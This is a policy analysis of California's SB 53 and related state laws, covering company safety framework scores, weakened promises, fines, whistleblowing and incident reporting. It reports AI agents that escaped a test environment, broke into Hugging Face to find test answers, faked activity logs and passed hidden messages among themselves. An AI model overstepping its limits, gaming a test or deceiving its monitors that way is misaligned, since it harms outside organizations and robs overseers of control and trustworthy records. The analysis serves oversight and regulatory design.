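| Company | Identifying risk | Analysing risk | Reducing risk | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
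| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

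The standard is deliberately demanding, so a score of 34 percent does not mean that a company is a third of the way to being safe. Scores are low even among the five companies that the researchers considered most advanced (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta), whose median is 21 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent.

That figure differs between governance and risk analysis, which affects what a law could require. A company that copied the best existing governance practices would score 75 percent, because some developers already have a risk officer, a board committee or a yearly outside audit. A legislature could require these now. A company that did the same for risk analysis would score only 39 percent, which suggests that nobody yet has good methods for a law to require.

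The most common gaps are where a regulator would most want something to check. Almost no company commits to looking for kinds of risk it has not already listed. Every company scores below 25 percent on defining how much risk it will accept, and many use words like "severe" without defining them. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model is 6 percent, because companies mostly describe research they hope to do. OpenAI's framework shows that more precise wording is possible. One of its danger thresholds is AI that, for several months, keeps producing a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

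Some frameworks also let a company relax its commitments because of what competitors do. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues graded allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached the same capability without equivalent ones. Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it justify releasing a model by comparing the model's added risk with the risk that competitors' models already pose. A company that uses such a provision is still complying with its framework, so the attorney general would have no breach to punish.

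The grades measure what companies wrote, not what they do, so a careless company with a detailed framework would outscore a careful one with a terse framework. SaferAI also helped G42, which came third, write its framework. Most of the grading was done before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but the researchers graded its older Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. This suggests that companies could limit their legal exposure by keeping their ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and making fewer in the document that the law enforces. A statute could prevent this by treating every published safety commitment about frontier models as part of the framework.

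### Promises that companies have weakened

During the grading, two companies revised their frameworks and lost marks. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside testers attack its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that doubled the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024, but changed the wording to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Neither company explained its changes clearly, so outsiders could not tell whether it had learned something or lowered its standards.

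SB 53 now requires companies to explain material changes to their safety promises, which is a real improvement, but they can still withdraw a promise before it comes due. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough, and it published extensive reasons for doing so. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades leading AI companies twice a year, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from July 2026. Promises to pause are probably the most expensive ones for a company to keep.

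### Compliance in 2026

The first public allegation of a breach came less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, described it as the first model the company was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped some of these safeguards, namely those meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

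OpenAI denied breaking the law. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only when a model had both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said the model lacked that autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

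Nobody with authority has publicly settled the question. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and SB 53 gives no agency the power to rule on what a framework means, so a binding answer requires a lawsuit. The law's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance, but it would not excuse the missing safeguards if a court decided that the framework required them.

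OpenAI labeled the model High without definitive evidence that it had reached that threshold. That looks cautious, but the label opened the company to the allegation. If regulators punish breaches without giving credit for early warnings, the next company may wait for proof before it classifies a model as dangerous.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented its safeguards for large-scale internal use. The Midas Project made a second allegation in September. It said that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its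 Astra models, according to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026).

Legislators could not tell how well companies were complying either. At a hearing on August 10, seven months after the law took effect, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Her remark is not evidence of widespread violations. Mission Local, which reported it, also reported that the outside researchers OpenAI voluntarily let investigate the hack agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were, so their investigation could reveal little about compliance.

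California's first major enforcement action followed in the autumn. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued on November 16.

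The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI has said that the July incident did not affect customer data or its services and that it is isolating its test environments more strictly.

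The title page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both far older than SB 53. Bonta has not made public his reasons for using these laws, but the available remedies may be one. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, and by early December the state had not announced any. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can ask a court to stop the practices and order the repayment of money and the surrender of profits. Drafters who want the attorney general to use a frontier AI law should at least include the remedies already available under the Unfair Competition Law.

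### What a broken promise costs

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company the law can fine and 0.01 percent for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The European Union's maximum is 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the larger company could be fined up to $300 million. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 30 percent of a model's computing cost, according to Wharton's *SB 53*, or $30 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

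A company that cared only about money would multiply the fine by the chance of having to pay it and compare the result with the cost of keeping its promise. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the state discovers a breach, sues and wins the maximum. The expected fine is then $100,000. Suppose also that keeping the promise would delay a new model by two weeks, and that the model would bring in 5 percent of the company's revenue. With revenue of $10 billion, the delay costs about $19 million:

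$10 billion × 5% × 14/365 ≈ $19 million

| | Revenue just above $500 million | Revenue of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York's and Illinois's maximum for a repeat violation | $3 million | $3 million |
| EU maximum | €15 million | $300 million |
| Expected fine in California, at a 10% chance | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected fine in the EU, at a 10% chance | €1.5 million | $30 million |
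| Revenue lost to a two-week delay | About $1 million | About $19 million |

The 10 percent, the 5 percent and the two weeks are all assumptions. The $19 million is revenue, not profit, and a delay postpones some sales without losing them. But if the company lost just a tenth of that amount, the delay would still cost it more than the maximum fine. Even if the state caught every breach, the $1 million fine would equal the revenue the larger company loses in about 18 hours of delay. Independent audits would make detection more likely, but they could not make a fine capped at $1 million a serious deterrent for the biggest developers. Under the European maximum, the expected fine would exceed the cost of the delay once regulators caught about 6 percent of breaches.

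The main uncertainty is how a court would count violations, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework. Releasing a model without a promised safeguard could be one violation, or a new one each day. California would need 300 violations at $1 million each to match the maximum European fine for a $10 billion company.

How a court counts violations matters even more in the case against OpenAI, where the penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 losses of control, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count differently in cases about misleading the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted violations by the number of misleading communications.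 The next frontier law should define a violation and tie the maximum penalty to revenue, or the strength of the deterrent will depend on how a judge counts.

### Reputation, lawsuits and insiders

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that a public breach can lose a company customers, recruits and political goodwill on top of the fine, and that a published framework may later help a court decide whether the company took reasonable care. Political pressure seems to have some effect. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. But that request came after its models had hacked another company. Companies retreated from promises to pause while several groups were publicly grading the companies, so concern for reputation evidently did not protect the most demanding commitments.

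The other reply is that employees will expose what the state cannot see. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* predicted in September 2025 that, without audits, catching a breach would depend "almost entirely on someone inside choosing to speak up". So far outsiders have done more than that prediction suggested. The Midas Project built its February case by comparing OpenAI's framework with its safety report, as any careful reader could have done. Outsiders can find missing or contradictory documents this way, but they cannot establish whether a safeguard described on paper was running.

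Insiders can sometimes answer that question, but SB 53's special protection doesn't cover most of them. They must use the state's general whistleblower statute, which the digest in the California Legislature's *SB 53* describes as protecting people who reasonably believe they are disclosing a violation of law. An engineer who sees the company break a clear promise in its framework should therefore have some protection. An engineer who sees a danger the framework doesn't forbid is in a much worse position. So is one whose company has made promises too vague for anyone to be sure they were broken, which means that vague frameworks weaken whistleblowing as well as prosecution.

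Even employees covered by the Act can win court orders and legal fees but not damages, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Wharton reports that critics worry the bar for protection is high enough to discourage people from coming forward. A new law could cover all staff and contractors, protect good-faith reports of serious danger even if no one has broken a rule, and allow damages for retaliation.

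A new law could also pay whistleblowers for information. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, but only in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a single violation could never qualify. Even without that threshold, a whistleblower would get at most $300,000 unless the fine were raised, and might be risking a career and company shares worth far more.

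Whistleblowers also can't report what nobody at the company has noticed. OpenAI told investigators that it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face informed it, days after the attack. To guard against failures like that one, someone needs to test the monitoring a company has promised before it fails. From January 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymised yearly figures on whistleblower reports, which will give the state a better idea of how often employees come forward.

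## Deciding which AI incidents must be reported

A state learns about a dangerous event only if its law counts the event as an incident or the company chooses to disclose it. SB 53's definition had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models were looking for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

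OpenAI's later technical report says the agents (models working through long tasks on their own) reached the internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between July 11 and July 13. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California State Assembly background paper for legislators, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local.

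Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and disclosed it the next day. In an update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) said its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. It published its full technical report on August 26.

Other companies then checked their own records. Kyla Guru, Anthropic's cyber threats policy manager, told legislators on August 10 that the company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations. An outside evaluator had left the test environment connected to the internet, and the organizations' names were very similar to those of the test's made-up targets. At the same hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, described a similar incident at Meta (transcript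 of the hearing, CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

Snow told the hearing that the Hugging Face event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, and that the public knew of these incidents because the companies had disclosed them voluntarily. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state's new reporting portal had received anything, Snow did not answer the question and said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic. The voluntary disclosures were also incomplete. OpenAI eventually told state investigators of more than 80 losses of control during testing, about three times as many as it had made public.

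### Why the intrusion fell outside SB 53

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. The intrusion plainly fails three of them.

| Kind of incident | What the statute requires | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury results | No known injury |
| Harm from the materialization of a catastrophic risk | A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | An autonomous cyberattack and an escape from control, but nothing near that scale of harm |
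| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results | Control lost, nobody known to be hurt |
| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | The deception happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Deception is the difficult category of incident. OpenAI acknowledges that its models circumvented the controls meant to isolate them, and the research nonprofit METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. On an ordinary reading, a model that falsifies the records its developer relies on is using deceptive techniques to subvert monitoring.

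The exclusion for evaluations does not clearly exempt OpenAI from reporting. It appears only in the law's deception clause, and it covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. That is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a sealed environment. It could argue that escaping from the environment is a kind of hacking, and a court might accept that, but it would be harder to argue that the test was designed to elicit faked logs. Some of the earlier misbehavior, in May, happened during training, not in an evaluation.

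The remaining requirement is materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the event a "warning shot" and evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. This comes close to conceding that the requirement was met. But the statute does not define how much of an increase is material or what baseline to use, and Snow did not explain to the hearing how his office had applied the clause. Cal OES's conclusion is defensible, though less obvious than its brief statement suggested.

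Whether an incident must be reported could also depend on the model's size, because the duty to report covers only frontier models. OpenAI describes the research model behind most of the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that also took part, but it has not said how much computing power it used to train either. Guru told legislators that one of Anthropic's three incidents involved a model below the frontier threshold. SB 53 encourages but does not require companies to report such cases.

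Summaries of the law often omit the deception clause. The Assembly's background paper, for example, describes the duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan said loss of control was reportable only if it could foreseeably lead to 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but the loss-of-control clause requires only a single injury. If the people who oversee the law misread which incidents must be reported, the companies' lawyers will probably choose whichever reading suits them.

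SB 53 contains two definitions of a critical safety incident. The one in its whistleblower chapter is broader. It covers general-purpose models of any size and includes theft of model weights that causes only property damage. The law uses this definition to decide which employees get special protection, but uses the narrower one to decide what their employer must report. The simplest amendment would use the broader definition for both, although that would not have made the Hugging Face intrusion reportable.

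### The same event under other laws

The New York and Illinois laws were not in force in July 2026, but they probably would not have required a report either. Both follow California's definitions closely, and their shorter deadlines apply only to events that meet the definitions.

By contrast, the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 defined safety incidents to include any event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", as the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2025) summarized it. An attack by hundreds of agents on an outside company is good evidence that a worse one is possible. The governor's amendments replaced that wording with California's.

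SB 1047, which was vetoed, also defined incidents by increased risk. Its list included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested and the critical failure of a developer's technical controls, both of which happened in this intrusion. Senator Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that he believed it would have covered the intrusion. He was judging his own bill, however, and the state would still have had to show that the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties. Still, the list would have given a regulator much stronger grounds for requiring a report than SB 53's deception clause.

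The European Code of Practice has the clearest rule. It counts a cyberattack involving a company's model as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is killed or injured, and gives the company five days to file a first report. But the EU's AI Act regulates models that companies place on the European market, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage. Any European duty to report would therefore probably have depended on GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller role.

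### Harm or near miss

The strongest argument for collecting near misses comes from aviation. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood what a controller had cleared them to do, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

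The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it confidential accounts of near misses. Analysts read each report, remove details that could identify the sender, and warn the aviation authorities about urgent hazards. The system has received more than two million reports and now gets around 100,000 a year. We don't know how many crashes it has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. But it does show that an industry can collect near misses in very large numbers without losing the trust of the people who report them.

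Legislators could borrow a definition from the rules for medical devices. American manufacturers must report a malfunction to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), even if it hurt nobody, when it would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. Under SB 53, whether a company must report an event depends mostly on whether it did terrible harm. A rule like the one for devices would make reporting depend on what the same failure could do next time. For the Hugging Face intrusion, that might mean considering what the same agents could do inside a hospital network.

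There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition that covers events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. It warns that this wording is not ready to go into a statute. Models often take improper shortcuts, most of which OpenAI describes as simple, such as finding a test's answers on a public website, and almost any of these could arguably count as a near miss.

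Cybersecurity regulators have already had to deal with many trivial reports. In 2018, soon after European data protection law began requiring companies to report breaches within 72 hours, Britain's data regulator was getting about 500 calls a week on its breach line. About a third were from organizations that decided, after talking to an officer, that they had nothing they needed to report. In December 2023, American securities regulators started requiring listed companies to disclose material cyberattacks. Companies also used the new disclosure for attacks they had not found to be material, and within six months an official was asking them to disclose those elsewhere so that investors could tell which attacks mattered.

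Both floods had the same cause: companies had to judge how serious an event was, and the cautious ones reported everything. A list of observable events would leave less to judgment. The next law could require a report whenever:

- a model enters another organization's systems without permission;
- a model gets out of an environment built to contain it and reaches the internet or another restricted network;
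- a model disables, evades or falsifies the monitoring meant to watch it;
- anyone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, whether or not harm follows.

Such a list would produce a manageable number of reports, at least for now. If five companies each reported as many events as OpenAI described to investigators, the total would be about 400, fewer than the aviation system receives in two days. The number will grow as companies run more agents and watch them more closely. A law could then require individual reports for events on the list and a quarterly count of failed attempts, such as when an agent tries to reach the internet and is blocked.

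The list will miss some dangers, such as a model giving real help to someone building a biological weapon without gaining unauthorized access to any computer. The law still needs a general clause to cover these. The FDA's test, based on what would happen if the failure recurred, is a better starting point than "materially increased catastrophic risk", which requires a company to declare its own model more dangerous before it has anything to report.

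### Models in training and testing

SB 53 does not exempt incidents inside a company, and its report form includes a question about whether the event involved internal use. But the law may not cover a model that is partway through training, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. This gap matters because OpenAI's agents first improvised a way to pass messages to each other during training runs in May. Lawmakers can close it by covering any model that a developer intends to train past the threshold, which is how SB 53 already defines the developer.

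In a LinkedIn post on August 21, OpenAI itself called for an amendment requiring developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. It described these as conduct that could get past an outside organization's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. It made the request in the last days of California's legislative session.

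Requiring developers to monitor for incidents would fix a weakness in SB 53. The law's reporting deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident, but its reporting rules don't require the company to look for one. Anthropic found its three cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search old logs. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to report and would have broken no reporting rule, so the current rules give developers a reason not to look.

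OpenAI's definition is still too narrow because it counts only attacks on outsiders. In late June and early July, the company's agents took over part of its own research infrastructure. That was the best warning anyone had of what came next, but the definition would not have counted it as a serious incident.

The main objection is cost. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells tools for controlling AI systems, argued that monitoring requirements would burden smaller developers and could give OpenAI a protective "moat". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, points out that OpenAI made a similar argument a year earlier, telling Newsom that early-stage teams often cannot absorb compliance costs that large firms can. The expense is real, judging by OpenAI's report that its new safeguards took substantial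 engineering work, use a meaningful amount of computing power and have delayed its research.

But the objection is mostly about who the duty covers, which legislators can decide. If monitoring applied only to large frontier developers, companies with revenue below $500 million wouldn't have to pay for it. Kimura accepted that the rules might both favor OpenAI and be necessary. The objection becomes stronger if a state lowers its computing threshold, as AB 1 would, without keeping a revenue test for the expensive duties. A simple duty to report known incidents costs little and can reasonably apply to everyone.

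Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticized OpenAI's earlier conduct towards SB 53, welcomed the request. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, he did so because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, and it helps for them to hear it from OpenAI.

### When the clock starts

The three states set different reporting deadlines, but the Hugging Face case suggests that when the deadline starts running matters more than its length. California's 15 days run from discovery. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, once a developer has reasonable grounds to believe that an incident has occurred, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Illinois uses the same test. Under this test, a company can't extend its deadline by delaying its conclusion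 that an incident occurred.

OpenAI had several chances to form such a belief. In late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On June 27 a security alert led responders to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. The company took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it knew about. It restarted the evaluations on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

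The table shows when the first report would have been due for each possible starting point if a law had covered these events from the beginning. It uses May 26 for the late-May observation.

| Clock starts | What someone at OpenAI knew | 24 hours | 72 hours | 5 days (EU Code, cybersecurity breach) | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet | May 27 | May 29 | May 31 | June 10 |
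| June 27 | An alert had exposed unusual activity by agents in a hacking test | June 28 | June 30 | July 2 | July 12 |
| July 5 | Agents had taken control of an internal service | July 6 | July 8 | July 10 | July 20 |
| July 20 | The agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | July 21 | July 23 | July 25 | August 4 |

A short reporting deadline helps only when the law makes the clock start early. The compromise of Hugging Face began on July 11. If the clock started on July 20, every deadline would fall after the damage, and OpenAI's public announcement on July 21 would have met them all. If it started on July 5, the state would have received a report by July 8 under a 72-hour deadline, three days before the attack. Under a 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived a week after the attack ended.

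A report on July 8 might not have stopped anything. OpenAI already had the facts, and Cal OES has no power to order a company to suspend a test. The report would more likely have helped inside the company, because someone senior would have had to sign a description of what the agents had done. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages, which a different team had seen in May. A law could address this by treating a company as knowing whatever its safety and security staff know.

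Even the final date is contested. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it made the discovery through an internal alert on July 19 and told Hugging Face the next day. But OpenAI told state investigators that Hugging Face had informed it. The outside researchers could not settle what the company knew and when, because they had agreed not to examine that question. If a penalty ever depends on the date of discovery, a regulator will need the internal alerts and messages, so the next law should require developers to preserve them.

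Companies worry, with some reason, that a 72-hour report will be wrong. OpenAI left the four other accounts out of its first announcement, disclosed them a week later, and issued its full report about four weeks after that. The usual solution is to require little at first and more later. Under the European Code, a company must update its initial report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. SB 53's form requires the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. A developer that learns more "may file an amended report", but it doesn't have to explain the cause or say what it has fixed.

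### Why people do not report

A legal duty to report incidents does not by itself ensure that they are reported. When the FBI infiltrated the Hive ransomware gang's systems in 2022, it found that only about 20 percent of the gang's victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. In 1986, congressional auditors found that hospitals had reported fewer than 1 percent of their medical device problems to the FDA. Most of those victims and hospitals had no legal duty to report, so these figures mainly reflect voluntary reporting, which is also what the AI incidents of 2026 were subject to in practice.

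A legal duty to report incidents helps, but some companies may still report late or not at all. Medical device manufacturers must report a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction to the FDA within 30 days. Alexander Everhart and colleagues, writing in the *BMJ* in 2025, examined about 4.4 million of these reports and found that 71 percent had arrived on time. About 9 percent came more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event, and these figures exclude events that manufacturers never reported.

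Aviation dealt with the problem by making it safer to report than to keep quiet. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, unless it involves a crime or an accident. In 1975 the agency tried to run a reporting program itself, but pilots didn't trust the body that could suspend their licenses. The program moved to NASA, which understood aviation and had no power to punish anyone.

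The state AI laws do roughly the reverse. In Illinois, a developer must send its report to the emergency management agency and to the attorney general, who can sue it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The company's lawyers will therefore read everything in the report as possible evidence. This arrangement is right when people were injured or someone's systems were broken into, because the state may need to act. But it also gives the company a reason to decide that it doesn't have to report a near miss that nobody outside would otherwise discover.

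In the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, Congress set a deadline of 72 hours for reporting substantial cyberattacks and 24 hours for reporting ransom payments. Regulators may not base enforcement against a company on what it reports, but the receiving agency can subpoena a company that it believes has failed to report. An AI law could protect prompt and honest reports of near misses in the same way, while punishing concealment heavily. The protection should cover the report, not the conduct it describes, so that a prosecutor who learned of a violation by other means could still bring a case.

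Unlike the aviation system, which protects individual pilots who know things their employers may prefer to keep quiet, the AI laws place the duty to report on companies. There are only a few frontier developers, and each could afford to comply. An engineer who watched agents pass notes in May was in a position more like the pilot's. SB 53 lets members of the public, presumably including engineers, report incidents to Cal OES, but Cal OES must review only the reports that developers send and may choose whether to review the rest. A confidential channel for staff, run by a body without enforcement powers, would cost little to add. In 2024, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed a similar combination of mandatory reports for serious events and voluntary ones for everything else.

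### Who receives the report, and who reads it

None of the three state laws requires a developer to tell the victim. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a rule forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. By September, OpenAI had agreed, at least in part. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said developers should have to send prompt written notice when their models, during development or evaluation, get past another organization's security and materially access, alter or destroy its protected systems or confidential information.

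This is probably the easiest addition to defend, because the victim can change its passwords and close the hole, which a state office can't do for it. But OpenAI's version depends on the word "materially", which would let the intruder's owner decide how much the intrusion mattered to the victim. Any unauthorized entry should trigger the requirement, since the victim is better placed to judge. Lehane also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, and wrote that OpenAI was still working out which ones. He said it was also developing its own framework for reporting cases of misalignment, where a model pursues a goal in ways that go against what people intended.

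Incident reports are useless if nobody studies them. Reports to the FDA about medical devices roughly doubled between 2003 and 2007, and in 2009 federal inspectors found that the agency did not consistently read them promptly. It now receives more than two million a year. A busy office can publish totals without noticing that several incidents had the same cause. The aviation system avoids this by having people with industry experience read the reports. State agencies may not be able to hire people with equivalent experience in AI, but a statute can at least set a deadline for the first review and require the agency to warn other developers when it finds a hazard they may share. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' reports, but the only thing it must produce from them is an annual summary.

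A common reporting format would also help. In 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, proposed one for AI incidents with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. If states adopted the same form, companies wouldn't have to describe one event three different ways, and analysts could compare cases across borders. California and New York let their agencies accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, so a shared form could later become a national one without new state legislation.

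### What the public finds out

California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so the public will have to rely on the states' anonymized annual summaries. Removing names works well in aviation because thousands of pilots could have sent any given report. But there are so few frontier AI developers that a description detailed enough to be useful will often identify the company. Removing those details may leave too little for anyone to learn from. A count of incidents that doesn't explain what went wrong would not help other developers prevent similar ones.

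Keeping incident reports from the public can do harm even when the regulator has them. For years the FDA let some device makers send certain malfunction reports to a database that the public could not search. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that this database had received reports of at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016. In 2016, the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden database. Surgeons who checked the public figures would have thought the staplers far safer than they were. The FDA then closed the program and released the data.

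Publishing incident reports in full would also be a mistake, because a report may describe a weakness that other companies have not yet fixed. In July 2026 the participants handled this sensibly on their own. OpenAI told the software's developer about the flaws that OpenAI's agents had exploited, and the detailed public accounts came later. A statute could require the same order, starting with immediate private notice to victims and affected suppliers. A public account would follow after a fixed period, unless the agency found that a specific danger remained.

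For incidents that affect outsiders, that account should name the company. California already requires businesses to tell people when hackers have stolen their personal data, and for large breaches the state publishes the notice, including the company's name. Near misses that stayed inside a developer could be described without naming it, in as much detail as the agency can give, to encourage the candor that makes these reports useful. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all of an AI company's cybersecurity problems. That limit is reasonable, but California learned from a blog post that an AI company's models had broken into another business on their own, which is not an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

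## Requiring independent audits: what is checked and who appoints the auditor

Incident reports contain only what a company has noticed and decided to tell the state. Independent audits would let outsiders check for themselves. Illinois has made them compulsory from 2028, California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, and AB 1 would put state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers. But "audit" can mean several different checks, and a law that requires one may leave out the others.

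A compliance auditor checks whether a company followed the law and its own framework by reading records, questioning staff and testing internal controls, the procedures meant to ensure that employees follow the company's rules. In a model evaluation, an outsider tests the model itself, for instance by measuring how well it can hack. Someone reviewing the company's risk report examines the company's argument that its models are safe enough, including the evidence it relied on and anything it left out.

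The Hugging Face intrusion shows how much the choice matters. Each check could have answered a different question beforehand.

| Check | What it could have established | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Whether OpenAI was running the monitoring and isolation it had promised | Whether those promises were strong enough |
| Model evaluation | Whether the models could escape a test environment and break into another company | Whether OpenAI's safeguards worked in daily use |
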